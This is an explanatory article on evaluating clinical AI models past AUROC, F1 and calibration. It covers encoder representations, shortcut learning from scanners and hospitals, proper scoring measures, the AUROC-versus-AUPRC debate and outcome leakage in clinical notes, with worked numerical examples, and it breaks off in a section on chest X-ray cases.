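# How to evaluate a clinical AI model beyond AUROC and F1: its representations, robustness and clinical reliability

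## Clinical models, their internal representations and the usual scores

A clinical AI model is a computer program that takes a patient's data and returns a prediction meant to inform care, such as the probability that the patient has pneumonia or will develop sepsis during a hospital stay. Developers build most current models with machine learning. They fit the model to past cases with known outcomes instead of writing diagnostic rules themselves, then check its predictions on cases they kept out of the fitting. The main measures they use for those checks are AUROC, F1 and calibration. All three compare predictions with outcomes and do not measure what happens inside the model between the patient's data and the prediction.

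### The main kinds of model

The type of data largely determines a model's design. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine* (Basile, Villaschi and colleagues, 2026) sorts cardiology data into tables, one-dimensional signals, images and free text, and these categories work for most of medicine.

Risk prediction from health records starts with data in tables. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the US record-software company Epic Systems, estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Its second version uses gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees added one after another, each fitted to the errors of those before it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists the inputs, which include age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and medication. Wong, Currey and colleagues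 (2026) report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model issues a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and that 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025.

An image classifier takes an image and returns a probability for each finding on its list. Chest X-rays are a common input, and the worked example below uses RAD-DINO, a Microsoft model for them.

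An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a recording of the heart's electrical activity, usually ten seconds long and taken through twelve leads. EchoNext-Mini combines the waveform with age, sex and a few standard measurements to estimate the probability of structural heart disease, such as a leaking valve or a weakened ventricle, which a doctor would normally confirm by ultrasound. Its developers built it using records from New York. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) ran it on the ECGs of 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital.

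Tissue-slide models analyse scanned microscope slides. EAGLE uses a slide of a lung tumour to estimate whether the tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. The mutation affects the choice of drugs, and detecting it otherwise requires a molecular test. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* describes a lung cancer model that processed new slides as a clinic scanned them, rather than archived slides.

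MedGemma, a family of medical language models from Google, takes an X-ray and a written question, such as whether the image shows fluid around a lung, and generates an answer word by word. Because language models produce text rather than a probability, an evaluator has to convert the answer into a yes or a no before applying any of the usual scores.

### From an X-ray to a risk

*Exploring scalable medical image encoders beyond text supervision* (Pérez-García, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) introduced RAD-DINO, and *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) documents a complete pipeline built on it. The pipeline takes an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels, enlarges it to 518 by 518, standardises the brightness and cuts it into a 37 by 37 grid of 1,369 squares, each 14 by 14 pixels.

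The squares then pass through the encoder, the part of a model that turns raw input into a representation. RAD-DINO's encoder is a vision transformer, a type of neural network, with about 87 million adjustable values. It converts each square into a list of numbers, then updates every list layer by layer using the others, so that the numbers for a patch of lung come to depend on what surrounds it. An extra list, which does not correspond to any square, collects information from the whole image. After the last layer, the 768 numbers in this list are the image's representation, also called its embedding. A representation is the list of numbers that a model computes internally for a patient, image or recording and uses to make its predictions.

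Nobody assigned a meaning to any of the 768 numbers in the representation, which came to hold whatever information helped the network with its training tasks. The developers started from DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, and continued its training on about 838,000 chest X-rays without diagnoses or reports. In one task, they hid parts of an image from the network, which had to predict the numbers that a second copy of the network computed for the hidden parts. In another, it had to produce matching numbers for a small crop and for the wider view of the same X-ray.

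The last step is a small classifier, in this pipeline a logistic regression. It rescales the 768 numbers to z₁ … z₇₆₈, multiplies each by a weight, adds a constant b and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁z₁ + … + w₇₆₈z₇₆₈))

A sum of −1.39 gives a risk of 0.20, and a sum of 0 gives 0.50, this pipeline's cut-off between "absent" and "present". Each finding has its own classifier with 769 values. The researchers fitted these values on labelled images while keeping the encoder frozen, so none of the encoder's 87 million values changed.

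The representation holds a good deal besides disease. On X-rays that radiologists had reported as showing no findings, Pérez-García and colleagues trained another simple classifier on the frozen encoder to predict the patient's sex, and it was right 99.6% of the time. A pneumonia classifier receives all of that information too, and its final risk does not show which parts of it mattered. (The Epic Sepsis Model has no representation in this sense, since its trees work directly on the recorded values. Tests of representations concern neural networks.)

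### How a flaw in one encoder can reach many tools

RAD-DINO is a small example of a foundation model, a model that is pretrained on large, mostly unlabelled datasets and whose representations developers reuse for many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) coined the term and warned that every model adapted from a foundation model inherits its defects. RAD-DINO's developers tested the same encoder on classifying findings, outlining anatomy and drafting reports, and *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) notes that the report generator MAIRA-2 also uses it.

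A classifier built on a frozen encoder inherits the encoder's faults because the representation is its only information about the patient. If the encoder discards a detail, such as a faint fracture line, no classifier built on it can recover that detail. An encoder can also record something irrelevant too prominently, such as the make of the scanner. If one scanner happened to serve the sicker patients in the training data, any classifier fitted to that data can use the scanner as a stand-in for the disease. *ECG-InterpBench* (Duan, 2026) raises the same concern about ECG models, where recording artefacts and peculiarities of one patient group could pass through a shared representation into every downstream model.

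*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that all ten of the tissue-slide foundation models it examined strongly encode the medical centre a slide came from, partly because centres stain tissue differently. When classifiers built on these models mistook one cancer type for another, the errors could be traced to slides of other cancer types from the same centre rather than to chance.

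In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's failures depend on its encoder. They froze 11 public encoders and trained four small final stages on each, for five tasks in which a model outlines a structure such as a polyp or a heart chamber. For every test image they computed the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the reference, and correlated these scores between pairs of models. Average correlations ranged across tasks from 0.87 to 0.96 for pairs that used the same encoder or two sizes of one encoder release, and from 0.23 to 0.68 for all other pairs. Using different encoders only partly reduced shared failures. Four models on four different encoders still failed together so often that they were equivalent, on average, to 1.6 to 2.9 independent models.

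The study only compared models that did the same task, so it does not show how often the same flaw would appear in both a pneumonia detector and a model that writes reports. A classifier may also give almost no weight to a faulty part of the representation. The risk of an inherited flaw is therefore a reason to test each tool rather than reject them all.

### The usual scores, computed on one table

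Most clinical models return a risk, and someone has to decide how high it must be to prompt action. That cut-off is the threshold. Once it is set, every patient falls into one of four groups, and the counts form the confusion table. Take 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have the outcome:

| | Outcome | No outcome | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 80 true positives (TP) | 180 false positives (FP) | 260 |
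| Not flagged | 20 false negatives (FN) | 720 true negatives (TN) | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Four scores follow directly from the counts:

| Score | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | TP / (TP + FN) | 80 / 100 = 0.80 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 720 / 900 = 0.80 |
| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 80 / 260 = 0.31 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 160 / 360 = 0.44 |

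Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. Both are calculated from patients grouped by outcome, which nobody knows at the time of prediction. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that clinicians need the positive predictive value, which is the probability of the outcome given a flag. Among 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the outcome, a model with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a positive predictive value of only 31%, because it flags 80 patients with the outcome and 180 without it.

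F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value at one chosen threshold. A harmonic mean stays closer to the smaller of its two parts than an ordinary average does, so 0.80 and 0.31 give 0.44 and not 0.55. True negatives do not appear in the formula. (Applied to the pixels of an outline instead of to patients, it yields the Dice score.)

A different threshold would produce a different table. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve covers all thresholds at once, by plotting sensitivity against 1 − specificity as the threshold moves from high to low. The table above contributes one point, at 0.20 across and 0.80 up. AUROC is the area under the curve, and it equals the chance that the model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, ties counting half:

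AUROC = P(score with outcome > score without) + ½ P(scores equal)

An AUROC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect ranking. Computing it requires the predicted risks as well as the counts. Suppose the model gave each of the 260 flagged patients a risk of 0.40 and each of the other 740 a risk of 0.05. There are 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without. The patient with the outcome has the higher risk in 80 × 720 = 57,600 pairs, and the two are tied in 28,800. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (57,600 + 14,400) / 90,000 = 0.80. A model that assigned more varied risks could produce the same table with an AUROC anywhere from 0.64 to 0.96, depending on how it ranked patients within the flagged and unflagged groups.

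RAD-DINO with a simple classifier reached 0.884 for pneumonia on a public benchmark. In *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction*, EAGLE reached 0.83 among 1,759 patients, while another model, DeepGEM, reached 0.68.

AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, whereas calibration is the agreement between those risks and the observed outcome rates. Of patients given a risk of 20%, about 20% should have the outcome. A calibration plot shows the observed rate against the predicted risk, either for groups of patients with similar predictions or as a smoothed curve. Perfect agreement lies on the diagonal. In the example, the observed rate was 0.31 where the model predicted 0.40, and 0.03 where it predicted 0.05. Both points fall below the diagonal, so the model overestimates risk.

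Three numbers summarise such a plot. Two of them use log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), and come from fitting a simple model to the observed outcomes:

- Calibration intercept: the value a in logit(observed risk) = a + logit(predicted risk). Zero is ideal, and a negative value means that predictions are too high on average. In the example a = −0.47; the model's risks add up to 141 expected cases, against 100 real ones.
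- Calibration slope: the value b in logit(observed risk) = c + b × logit(predicted risk), where c is a second fitted constant. One is ideal. Below one, the predictions are too extreme; above one, they cluster too tightly. The example gives 1.09, close to ideal.
- Expected calibration error: the average gap between predicted and observed risk, with each group weighted by its share of patients. Here it is 0.26 × 0.092 + 0.74 × 0.023 = 0.041, or about four percentage points.

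A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Otabor and colleagues found that EchoNext-Mini ranked the Boston patients well for reduced ejection fraction, a sign of a weak heart muscle, with an AUROC of 0.835. But its average predicted risk was 40%, while 16% of the patients had the condition. The model had a similar bias on its own New York test data, so the move to Boston was not the main cause.

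### Interpretability, robustness and clinical reliability

Good values on all these scores do not establish whether a model's representation is interpretable, or whether the model is robust and clinically reliable. A representation is interpretable if a person can find out what its numbers encode and match parts of it to things a clinician would recognise. A model is robust if its performance holds at another hospital, on a poorer image or in a different group of patients. It is clinically reliable if its risk estimates are accurate enough, and its alerts appropriate enough, that acting on them leaves patients better off.

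*Before the Clinic* (Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher, 2025) cites interviews in which clinicians regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation, although it describes how far to trust a prediction, not how the model reached it. The paper's own framework separates interpretability from calibration, uncertainty and robustness, and all four are meant to prepare for clinical evaluation, not replace it.

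The first Epic Sepsis Model was not robust, even though it was a penalised regression, one of the simplest kinds of prediction model. Its developer had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside evaluations covering 922,754 patients or hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.65.

Its successor did better on that measure but still flagged many patients who did not have sepsis. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own records, and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, the positive predictive value was between 0.13 and 0.26, so at the lowest-scoring site about 87 of every 100 flagged encounters did not meet the criteria for sepsis. Whether alerts at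 that rate are worth having depends on what staff do in response and how much harm a missed case causes, the kind of trade-off that net benefit quantifies. Van Calster and colleagues state that good ranking and good calibration do not by themselves justify using a model for decisions.

Information that is easy to read from a model's representation can even be a sign that the model is not robust. In the ten pathology models, the medical centre was easier to predict from the representation than the cancer type was, which is a reason to distrust the models at other centres.

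An opaque model may still help patients. Basile and colleagues regard randomised trials as the gold standard for establishing this, and a trial compares how patients fare with and without the model, so it doesn't require understanding the model's representation. But a trial's result applies most securely to hospitals like those that took part, and it is hard to tell which hospitals are similar in the relevant ways without some knowledge of what the model relies on.

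## What AUROC, F1 and calibration cannot show

Two models can have the same AUROC and F1 and both be perfectly calibrated, even if one has learned to recognise the disease and the other only the machine that recorded the patient's data.

### Two models with equal scores

Hospital 1 X-rays 1,000 patients, of whom 500 are ill. One lung sign appears in 80% of the ill patients and 20% of the healthy ones. Staff use a portable scanner mainly for patients too sick to leave their beds, so they use it for 80% of the ill patients and 20% of the healthy ones. Within each group, having the sign is unrelated to which scanner took the image.

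Model A looks only for the lung sign. It predicts a risk of 0.8 when it finds the sign and 0.2 otherwise. Model B detects only the scanner, and predicts 0.8 for a portable image and 0.2 for any other. Both models produce this table:

| | Ill | Healthy | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk 0.8 | 400 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Predicted risk 0.2 | 100 | 400 | 0.20 |

At a threshold of 0.5, F1 is 800 / (800 + 100 + 100) = 0.80. Of the 250,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient, the ill patient has the higher predicted risk in 160,000 and the two tie in 80,000, so the AUROC is also 0.80. The predicted risks match the observed rates exactly. A larger sample from hospital 1 would give the same results.

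The two models disagree about whether to flag 320 of the 1,000 patients. Each is right about 160 of those, so even a patient-by-patient comparison gives no reason to prefer either model.

In hospital 2, half the patients are again ill and the lung sign is as informative as before, but staff use the portable scanner for half of the ill patients and half of the healthy ones. Model A's scores do not change. Model B's AUROC drops to 0.5 and its F1 to 0.50, and half the patients are ill whether it predicts a risk of 0.8 or 0.2. The calibration intercept alone would not reveal this, because Model B's average predicted risk is still 0.5, which matches the share of ill patients, and so the intercept stays at its ideal value of 0. The calibration slope falls from 1 to 0.

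An evaluator could have detected model B's shortcut in hospital 1 by computing AUROC separately for each scanner. Model B assigns every portable image the same risk, so its AUROC among those images is 0.5, while model A's is still 0.80. But this check requires that someone recorded which scanner was used and suspected that it mattered, and real shortcuts have often involved properties that nobody thought to check.

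### What AUROC averages over

AUROC covers every possible threshold, including those no clinician would use. Van Calster and colleagues use the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Clinicians from several countries put the reasonable thresholds for extensive surgery between 5% and 40%. Two women with estimated risks of 60% and 90% would therefore get the same operation, yet ranking them correctly still raises the model's AUROC.

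*Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, a 2026 editorial by Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, proposes choosing models by a local AUROC or by average net benefit, each computed only over thresholds that make clinical sense. Van Calster and colleagues accept net benefit but advise against the partial AUROC, which keeps only the part of the curve above some minimum sensitivity or specificity. A minimum sensitivity of 90% can correspond to very different risk thresholds in different populations, so it has no fixed relation to the harm of a missed case or an unnecessary operation.

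AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients by risk. Dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would therefore leave its AUROC at 0.91, even though no woman would then reach the threshold for extensive surgery.

AUROC also takes no account of prevalence, the share of patients who have the outcome. The table below takes a model with a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.80 and only two risk levels, and applies it to populations with different prevalences:

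| Prevalence | AUROC | Positive predictive value | F1 | F1 if everyone is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2% | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

At 2% prevalence, 1,000 patients include 20 with the outcome. The model finds 16 of them and also flags 196 people without it, so a nurse has to respond to 212 alerts. AUROC stays constant if only prevalence changes, which makes it useful for measuring how well the model separates the two groups but of little help in judging the nurse's workload.

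### Why F1 moves when the model does not

In the same table, F1 falls from 0.80 to 0.14 although the model classifies each type of patient exactly as before. A difference in F1 between two hospitals may therefore reflect only a difference in how common the disease is. Even a rule that flags every patient has an F1 of 0.67 at a prevalence of 50%, so an F1 means little unless the prevalence is reported with it.

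Suppose 9,000 more healthy patients join the population with 10% prevalence, and the model correctly leaves them all unflagged. Its specificity rises from 0.80 to 0.98, but its F1 stays at 0.44 because the formula omits true negatives. In medicine, a true negative is usually a person spared a test or treatment, so an evaluation should give it some weight.

F1 also depends on which group the evaluator calls positive. The same predictions give an F1 of 0.44 if the positive group is the 100 patients who have the outcome, and 0.88 if it is the 900 patients who don't.

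### Errors that average calibration hides

Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before:

- Mean calibration requires the average predicted risk to equal the overall outcome rate.
- Weak calibration also requires a slope of one.
- Moderate calibration requires the whole calibration plot to lie on the diagonal.
- Strong calibration requires predicted and observed risks to agree for every combination of patient characteristics in the model, which is practically unachievable.

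Model B in hospital 2 is calibrated at the first level but not the second. A model can also be well calibrated without being able to tell patients apart. A model that gave all 1,000 patients in hospital 1 a risk of 0.5 would be calibrated at the first and third levels but have an AUROC of 0.5.

Model A looks for the right thing, and it too has errors that the overall calibration plot does not reveal. Splitting its patients in hospital 1 by scanner gives:

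| Group | Patients | Model A's risk | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable scanner, sign present | 340 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Portable scanner, sign absent | 160 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Other scanner, sign present | 160 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Other scanner, sign absent | 340 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The model underestimates risk for the bedridden patients on the portable scanner and overestimates it for the rest, and the two errors cancel in the average. Plotting calibration separately for groups chosen in advance can expose such errors. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues drew separate plots for premenopausal and postmenopausal women.

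However, good calibration within subgroups does not rule out a shortcut. Model B uses no information about the lungs, yet it is perfectly calibrated for each scanner in hospital 1, so comparing the models by calibration within scanner groups would favour it.

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that average performance on a test set can hide systematic failure on particular subtypes of a disease, and recommends reporting results separately for each group at clinically defined thresholds.

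### Proper measures

A measure is proper if, on average over many samples, no model scores better than one that gives the correct probabilities. It is strictly proper if every other model scores worse, and semi-proper if some other models can score equally well. On an improper measure, a model with wrong probabilities can score better than one with the correct probabilities.

Van Calster and colleagues demonstrated the difference in a simulation where they knew each patient's true risk. They generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients each, with an outcome rate of about 30%, and set the threshold for action at a risk of 10%. They then scored the true risks and ten distorted versions of them. In two of the distortions below, they divided the risks under a chosen cut point by 10 and pushed the risks above it close to 1.

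| Risks | AUROC | Brier score | Accuracy | F1 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risks | 0.746 | 0.177 | 0.408 | 0.500 | 0.231 |
| Distorted around the outcome rate | 0.746 | 0.270 | 0.678 | 0.563 | 0.183 |
| Distorted around 0.5 | 0.746 | 0.232 | 0.737 | 0.437 | 0.096 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0, so lower is better. It is strictly proper, and the true risks have the best score. AUROC is semi-proper and gives the true and distorted risks the same score, because these distortions leave the order of the patients unchanged. F1 and accuracy, the share of patients classified correctly, are improper here. A distorted model had the highest F1, and the model with the highest accuracy had the lowest net benefit of all eleven.

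Acting when a patient's risk reaches 10% implies that missing a case is nine times as bad as acting unnecessarily, so a model that estimates risk correctly should flag many healthy people at that threshold. Net benefit applies this nine-to-one weight, while accuracy and F1 penalise false positives by amounts unrelated to it.

The same thing happened with real patients when Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. They found 23% more cancers than the model's risks implied, so they corrected the risks with a simple recalibration. At the 10% threshold, the corrected model missed 7 cancers instead of 20 and wrongly flagged about 269 women instead of 164. That is about eight more false alarms for each additional cancer found, slightly fewer than the nine that the threshold allows, so net benefit rose slightly, from 0.443 to 0.444. But F1 fell from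 0.818 to 0.756, so a team that tuned its model by F1 would have rejected the correction.

The review judges 32 measures on two characteristics: whether the measure is proper, and whether it clearly assesses either statistical performance or the value of decisions, with the harms of errors correctly weighted. Seventeen measures have both, including AUROC, the calibration measures, the Brier score and net benefit. Fourteen have one, and F1 is the only measure with neither. The version published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, gives the same count. It recommends that every evaluation include AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome.

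Van Calster and colleagues still allow sensitivity and positive predictive value as descriptive measures, although both are also improper, provided that sensitivity is reported with specificity and positive predictive value with negative predictive value. They also don't extend their verdict on F1 to tasks such as finding lesions in an image, where it may be unclear what would count as a true negative.

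A proper measure also does not protect against shortcuts, because the "correct" probabilities are those of the population being tested. The scanner does predict illness in hospital 1, so a third model that used both the lung sign and the scanner would be perfectly calibrated there. It would also beat model A, with an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.80 and a Brier score of 0.118 against 0.160. In hospital 2 its AUROC would drop to about 0.73, below model A's, so choosing by even the best statistics available in hospital 1 would mean picking the model that does worse in hospital 2.

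### The dispute over the precision-recall curve

When outcomes are rare, many researchers replace AUROC with the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The curve plots precision (positive predictive value) against recall (sensitivity) as the threshold changes. A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence. The model in the prevalence table has a constant AUROC of 0.80, but its AUPRC is 0.74 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.27 at 10% and 0.06 at 2%.

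A model can have a high AUROC and still miss most of the patients it is meant to find. Ventura, Andrade and colleagues show this in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, a study of 17,018 patients admitted with COVID-19 to 41 Brazilian hospitals, 9.5% of whom went on to need dialysis. Their model for predicting dialysis had an AUROC of 0.928, but at a threshold of 0.5 it found only 37% of the patients who needed dialysis, and only 54% of the patients it flagged went on to need it. Rebalancing the training data raised recall and lowered precision but barely changed AUROC.

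*Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* gives a similar example with HER2, a tumour marker that guides drug treatment and was present in about 21% of the slides. At the default threshold, the models found only 7 to 8% of the positive slides, although their AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.74 look passable. Their AUPRCs were 0.41 to 0.45.

The results in both studies look alarming largely because of the threshold. A cut-off of 0.5 makes sense only if a missed case and a false alarm are equally harmful, and a lower one would have caught more of the patients who needed dialysis. The results still show that AUROC cannot describe performance at a chosen threshold. Neither can AUPRC, which also averages over thresholds, so the pathology benchmark also calls for the positive predictive value at the chosen threshold.

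McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out mathematically how the two areas differ. Let t run over the scores of the patients with the outcome. Let FPR(t) be the share of patients without the outcome who score above t, and let flagged(t) be the share of all patients who do. Then:

AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − prevalence) × average of [FPR(t) / flagged(t)]

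A false positive counts for more near the top of the ranking, where the divisor, flagged(t), is small. Suppose a model ranks ten patients, two of whom are ill, and places the ill patients second and fifth. The AUROC is 0.75, and the AUPRC, computed as the average precision at the two ill patients, is 0.45. Moving the first ill patient from second to first raises AUROC to 0.81 and AUPRC to 0.70. Moving the other from fifth to fourth also raises AUROC to 0.81, but raises AUPRC only to 0.50.

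Whether a metric should emphasize the top of the ranking, as AUPRC does, depends on how a hospital will use the model. A rare outcome is not enough reason to choose AUPRC. McDermott and colleagues recommend it where false positives are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, such as when a laboratory picks a few candidate molecules for expensive tests. In early cancer screening, the harmful mistake is ranking patients with cancer near the bottom, and AUPRC gives such mistakes the least weight.

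The paper's third result concerns fairness. If a model is perfectly calibrated for a patient group with much lower prevalence than another, the single correction that most improves AUPRC will almost certainly be in the higher-prevalence group. In simulations with prevalences of 5% and 1%, selecting changes by AUPRC favoured the 5% group and, in one version, worsened the ranking of the 1% group. Selecting by AUROC improved the ranking of both groups.

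The evidence from real data is weaker. On four public datasets, results were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences, but the bias towards the higher-prevalence group grew as the gap in prevalence widened. McDermott and colleagues call their assumption of perfect calibration restrictive. They also found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data, 167 of which cited no source for the claim.

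*The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) found, using simulations and a case study, that the ROC curve is robust to class imbalance, while the precision-recall curve is so sensitive to it that the effect of prevalence is hard to separate from the quality of the model. Van Calster and colleagues advise against using the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for clinical decision support because it ignores true negatives without accounting for how harmful each type of error is.

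*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* still describes AUPRC as more informative than AUROC when classes are severely imbalanced. *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data* (2026) compared 20 combinations of classifier and resampling method on each of three datasets in which fewer than 3% of cases were positive, and AUROC was high even for poor models. The paper recommends F2 and the Matthews correlation coefficient as the main scores, with AUPRC in support. F2 is a version of F1 that gives recall more weight, and the Matthews coefficient is the correlation between the predicted and true classes. The datasets cover card fraud, yeast proteins and ozone levels, so the paper offers no direct evidence about patients. It also cites a reasonable defence of AUPRC from other researchers, that its sensitivity to prevalence is useful when the test data have the same prevalence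 as the place where the model will run.

In *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, Chicco and Jurman (2023) proposed the MCC as the standard measure for classifiers. Three years later, the editorial Jurman co-wrote with Cabitza listed it among the scores that shift with prevalence despite a reputation for robustness.

One attempted repair is to rescale the precision-recall curve. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for evaluating models, includes an older method that replaces precision with precision gain, where π is the prevalence:

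precision gain = (precision − π) / ((1 − π) × precision)

For the model in the prevalence table, this comes to 0.75 at all three prevalences. Recall is rescaled with the same formula, but its gain still rises from 0.75 at a prevalence of 50% to 0.99 at 2%. The toolbox's developers also found a previously undescribed problem in the original method for calculating the area under the rescaled curve, so evaluators should check which method their software uses.

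For a clinical evaluation, AUROC is a safer summary of ranking than AUPRC, and precision and recall at the intended threshold provide the information people usually want from AUPRC. AUPRC can still help in choosing between models tested on the same patients when staff can act on only the few highest scores, but comparing its values across hospitals with different prevalences is a mistake.

### What the usual scores are good for

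A low AUROC and poor calibration need different fixes. A low AUROC suggests that the model needs better information about the patient, since no adjustment that preserves the order of the predicted risks can raise the AUROC. Poor calibration with a good AUROC is often easier to fix. Recalibrating ADNEX brought the expected number of cancers into line with the observed number and left its AUROC at 0.911.

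Both also work for comparing models on the same patients, if there are enough patients. Van Calster and colleagues cite early guidance of at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group, and more specific sample-size calculations have since appeared. In a population with 2% prevalence, finding 100 cases would require about 5,000 patients. Cabitza and colleagues criticise ranking models by the second and third decimal places without confidence intervals. ADNEX's interval ran from 0.89 to 0.93 with 434 cancers, so a score of 0.92 for another model on a different sample would not show that it was better.

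The scores are most informative when the test data differ from the training data in a way that matters. Models A and B could not be separated by AUROC in hospital 1, but they could in hospital 2. Most robustness tests change the hospital, the image quality or the patient group and then recompute the same scores.

Once a model is in use, its predictions can change the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will do badly even with treatment, so doctors withhold a treatment that would have helped them. The patients then do badly, and the model appears accurate. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues call such cases harmful self-fulfilling prophecies, and show that a model can keep good discrimination or calibration after deployment while making patients worse off.

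## Checking the data and the model for leaks and shortcuts

The model that recognised only the scanner had the same AUROC, F1 and calibration as the one that looked for disease. To catch such a model, an evaluator has to examine the data as well as the predictions, preferably in this order:

1. Fix the moment at which the model will make its prediction.
2. Remove all information that would not yet exist at that moment.
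3. List possible confounders, meaning properties of the patients, machines or records that may be associated with the outcome without being the disease signal sought.
4. Measure how strongly each confounder is associated with the outcome and how easily a network can detect it in the input.
5. Test whether the finished model uses it.

The first four steps need only the dataset, so a team can complete them before it trains or buys a model.

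### Removing information from the future

The moment of prediction should be defined precisely enough to program, such as "at 6 p.m. on the day of surgery, predict whether the patient will go home the next day". Each input then needs a time stamp for when it entered the record, which may be long after the event it describes. A laboratory may report a result hours after a nurse drew the blood, and hospitals often assign billing codes after the patient has left.

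Free-text notes can leak the outcome even when their time stamps are correct. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, studied 1,956 hospital stays for planned spine surgery, 438 of which ended the day after the operation. They trained BioClinicalBERT, a language model for clinical text, to predict next-day discharge from the notes. Notes from the day of surgery often state the team's plans, such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow". A model can score well by detecting these plans without learning anything about who recovers quickly.

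The researchers first applied SHAP, a method that estimates how much each word raised or lowered a prediction, to the training notes. Some of the most influential words were also on a list of discharge terms they had drawn up, which included "discharge", "dc", "home" and "tomorrow". They replaced these words with a mask symbol in the training notes and trained an otherwise identical model. They then tested both models on the same notes, with no words hidden:

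| | AUROC | AUPRC | Precision | Recall | F1 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.093 |
| Retrained model | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.071 |

After retraining, discrimination fell slightly, but the calibration curve improved, as did the Brier score, by about a quarter. For every 100 patients who went home the next day, the original model identified 68 and produced about 43 false positives, while the retrained model identified 57 and produced about 29.

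It is less clear that the retrained model relies on better evidence. Cho and colleagues did not train a comparison model with randomly chosen words hidden, so the changes may partly come from hiding any words at all. The mask symbol may also have become a cue, since it marked where a note mentioned discharge. The test notes contained no mask symbols, and this alone could have made the retrained model more cautious. Masking single words can also leave the discharge plan readable. In the paper's example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", the procedure hides only "tomorrow".

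The choice of notes may have introduced another leak. For patients who went home the next day, the researchers kept only notes from the day of surgery. For everyone else, they removed notes written on or after the day before discharge. Taken literally, this rule would allow notes from the fourth day after surgery for a patient who stayed six days, and any mention of that day would reveal that the patient had not gone home early. However, the paper elsewhere describes all the inputs as notes from the day of surgery. Using the same cut-off for every patient avoids the problem.

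Models built on coded data outperformed both text models, with AUROCs up to 0.95. They relied mainly on procedure codes and demographic details, which Cho and colleagues consider clinically plausible. An evaluator should still check when each procedure code entered the record.

### Two chest X-ray cases

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) showed early on, in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, that a hospital can act as a shortcut. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking patients in the combined Mount Sinai and NIH data by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

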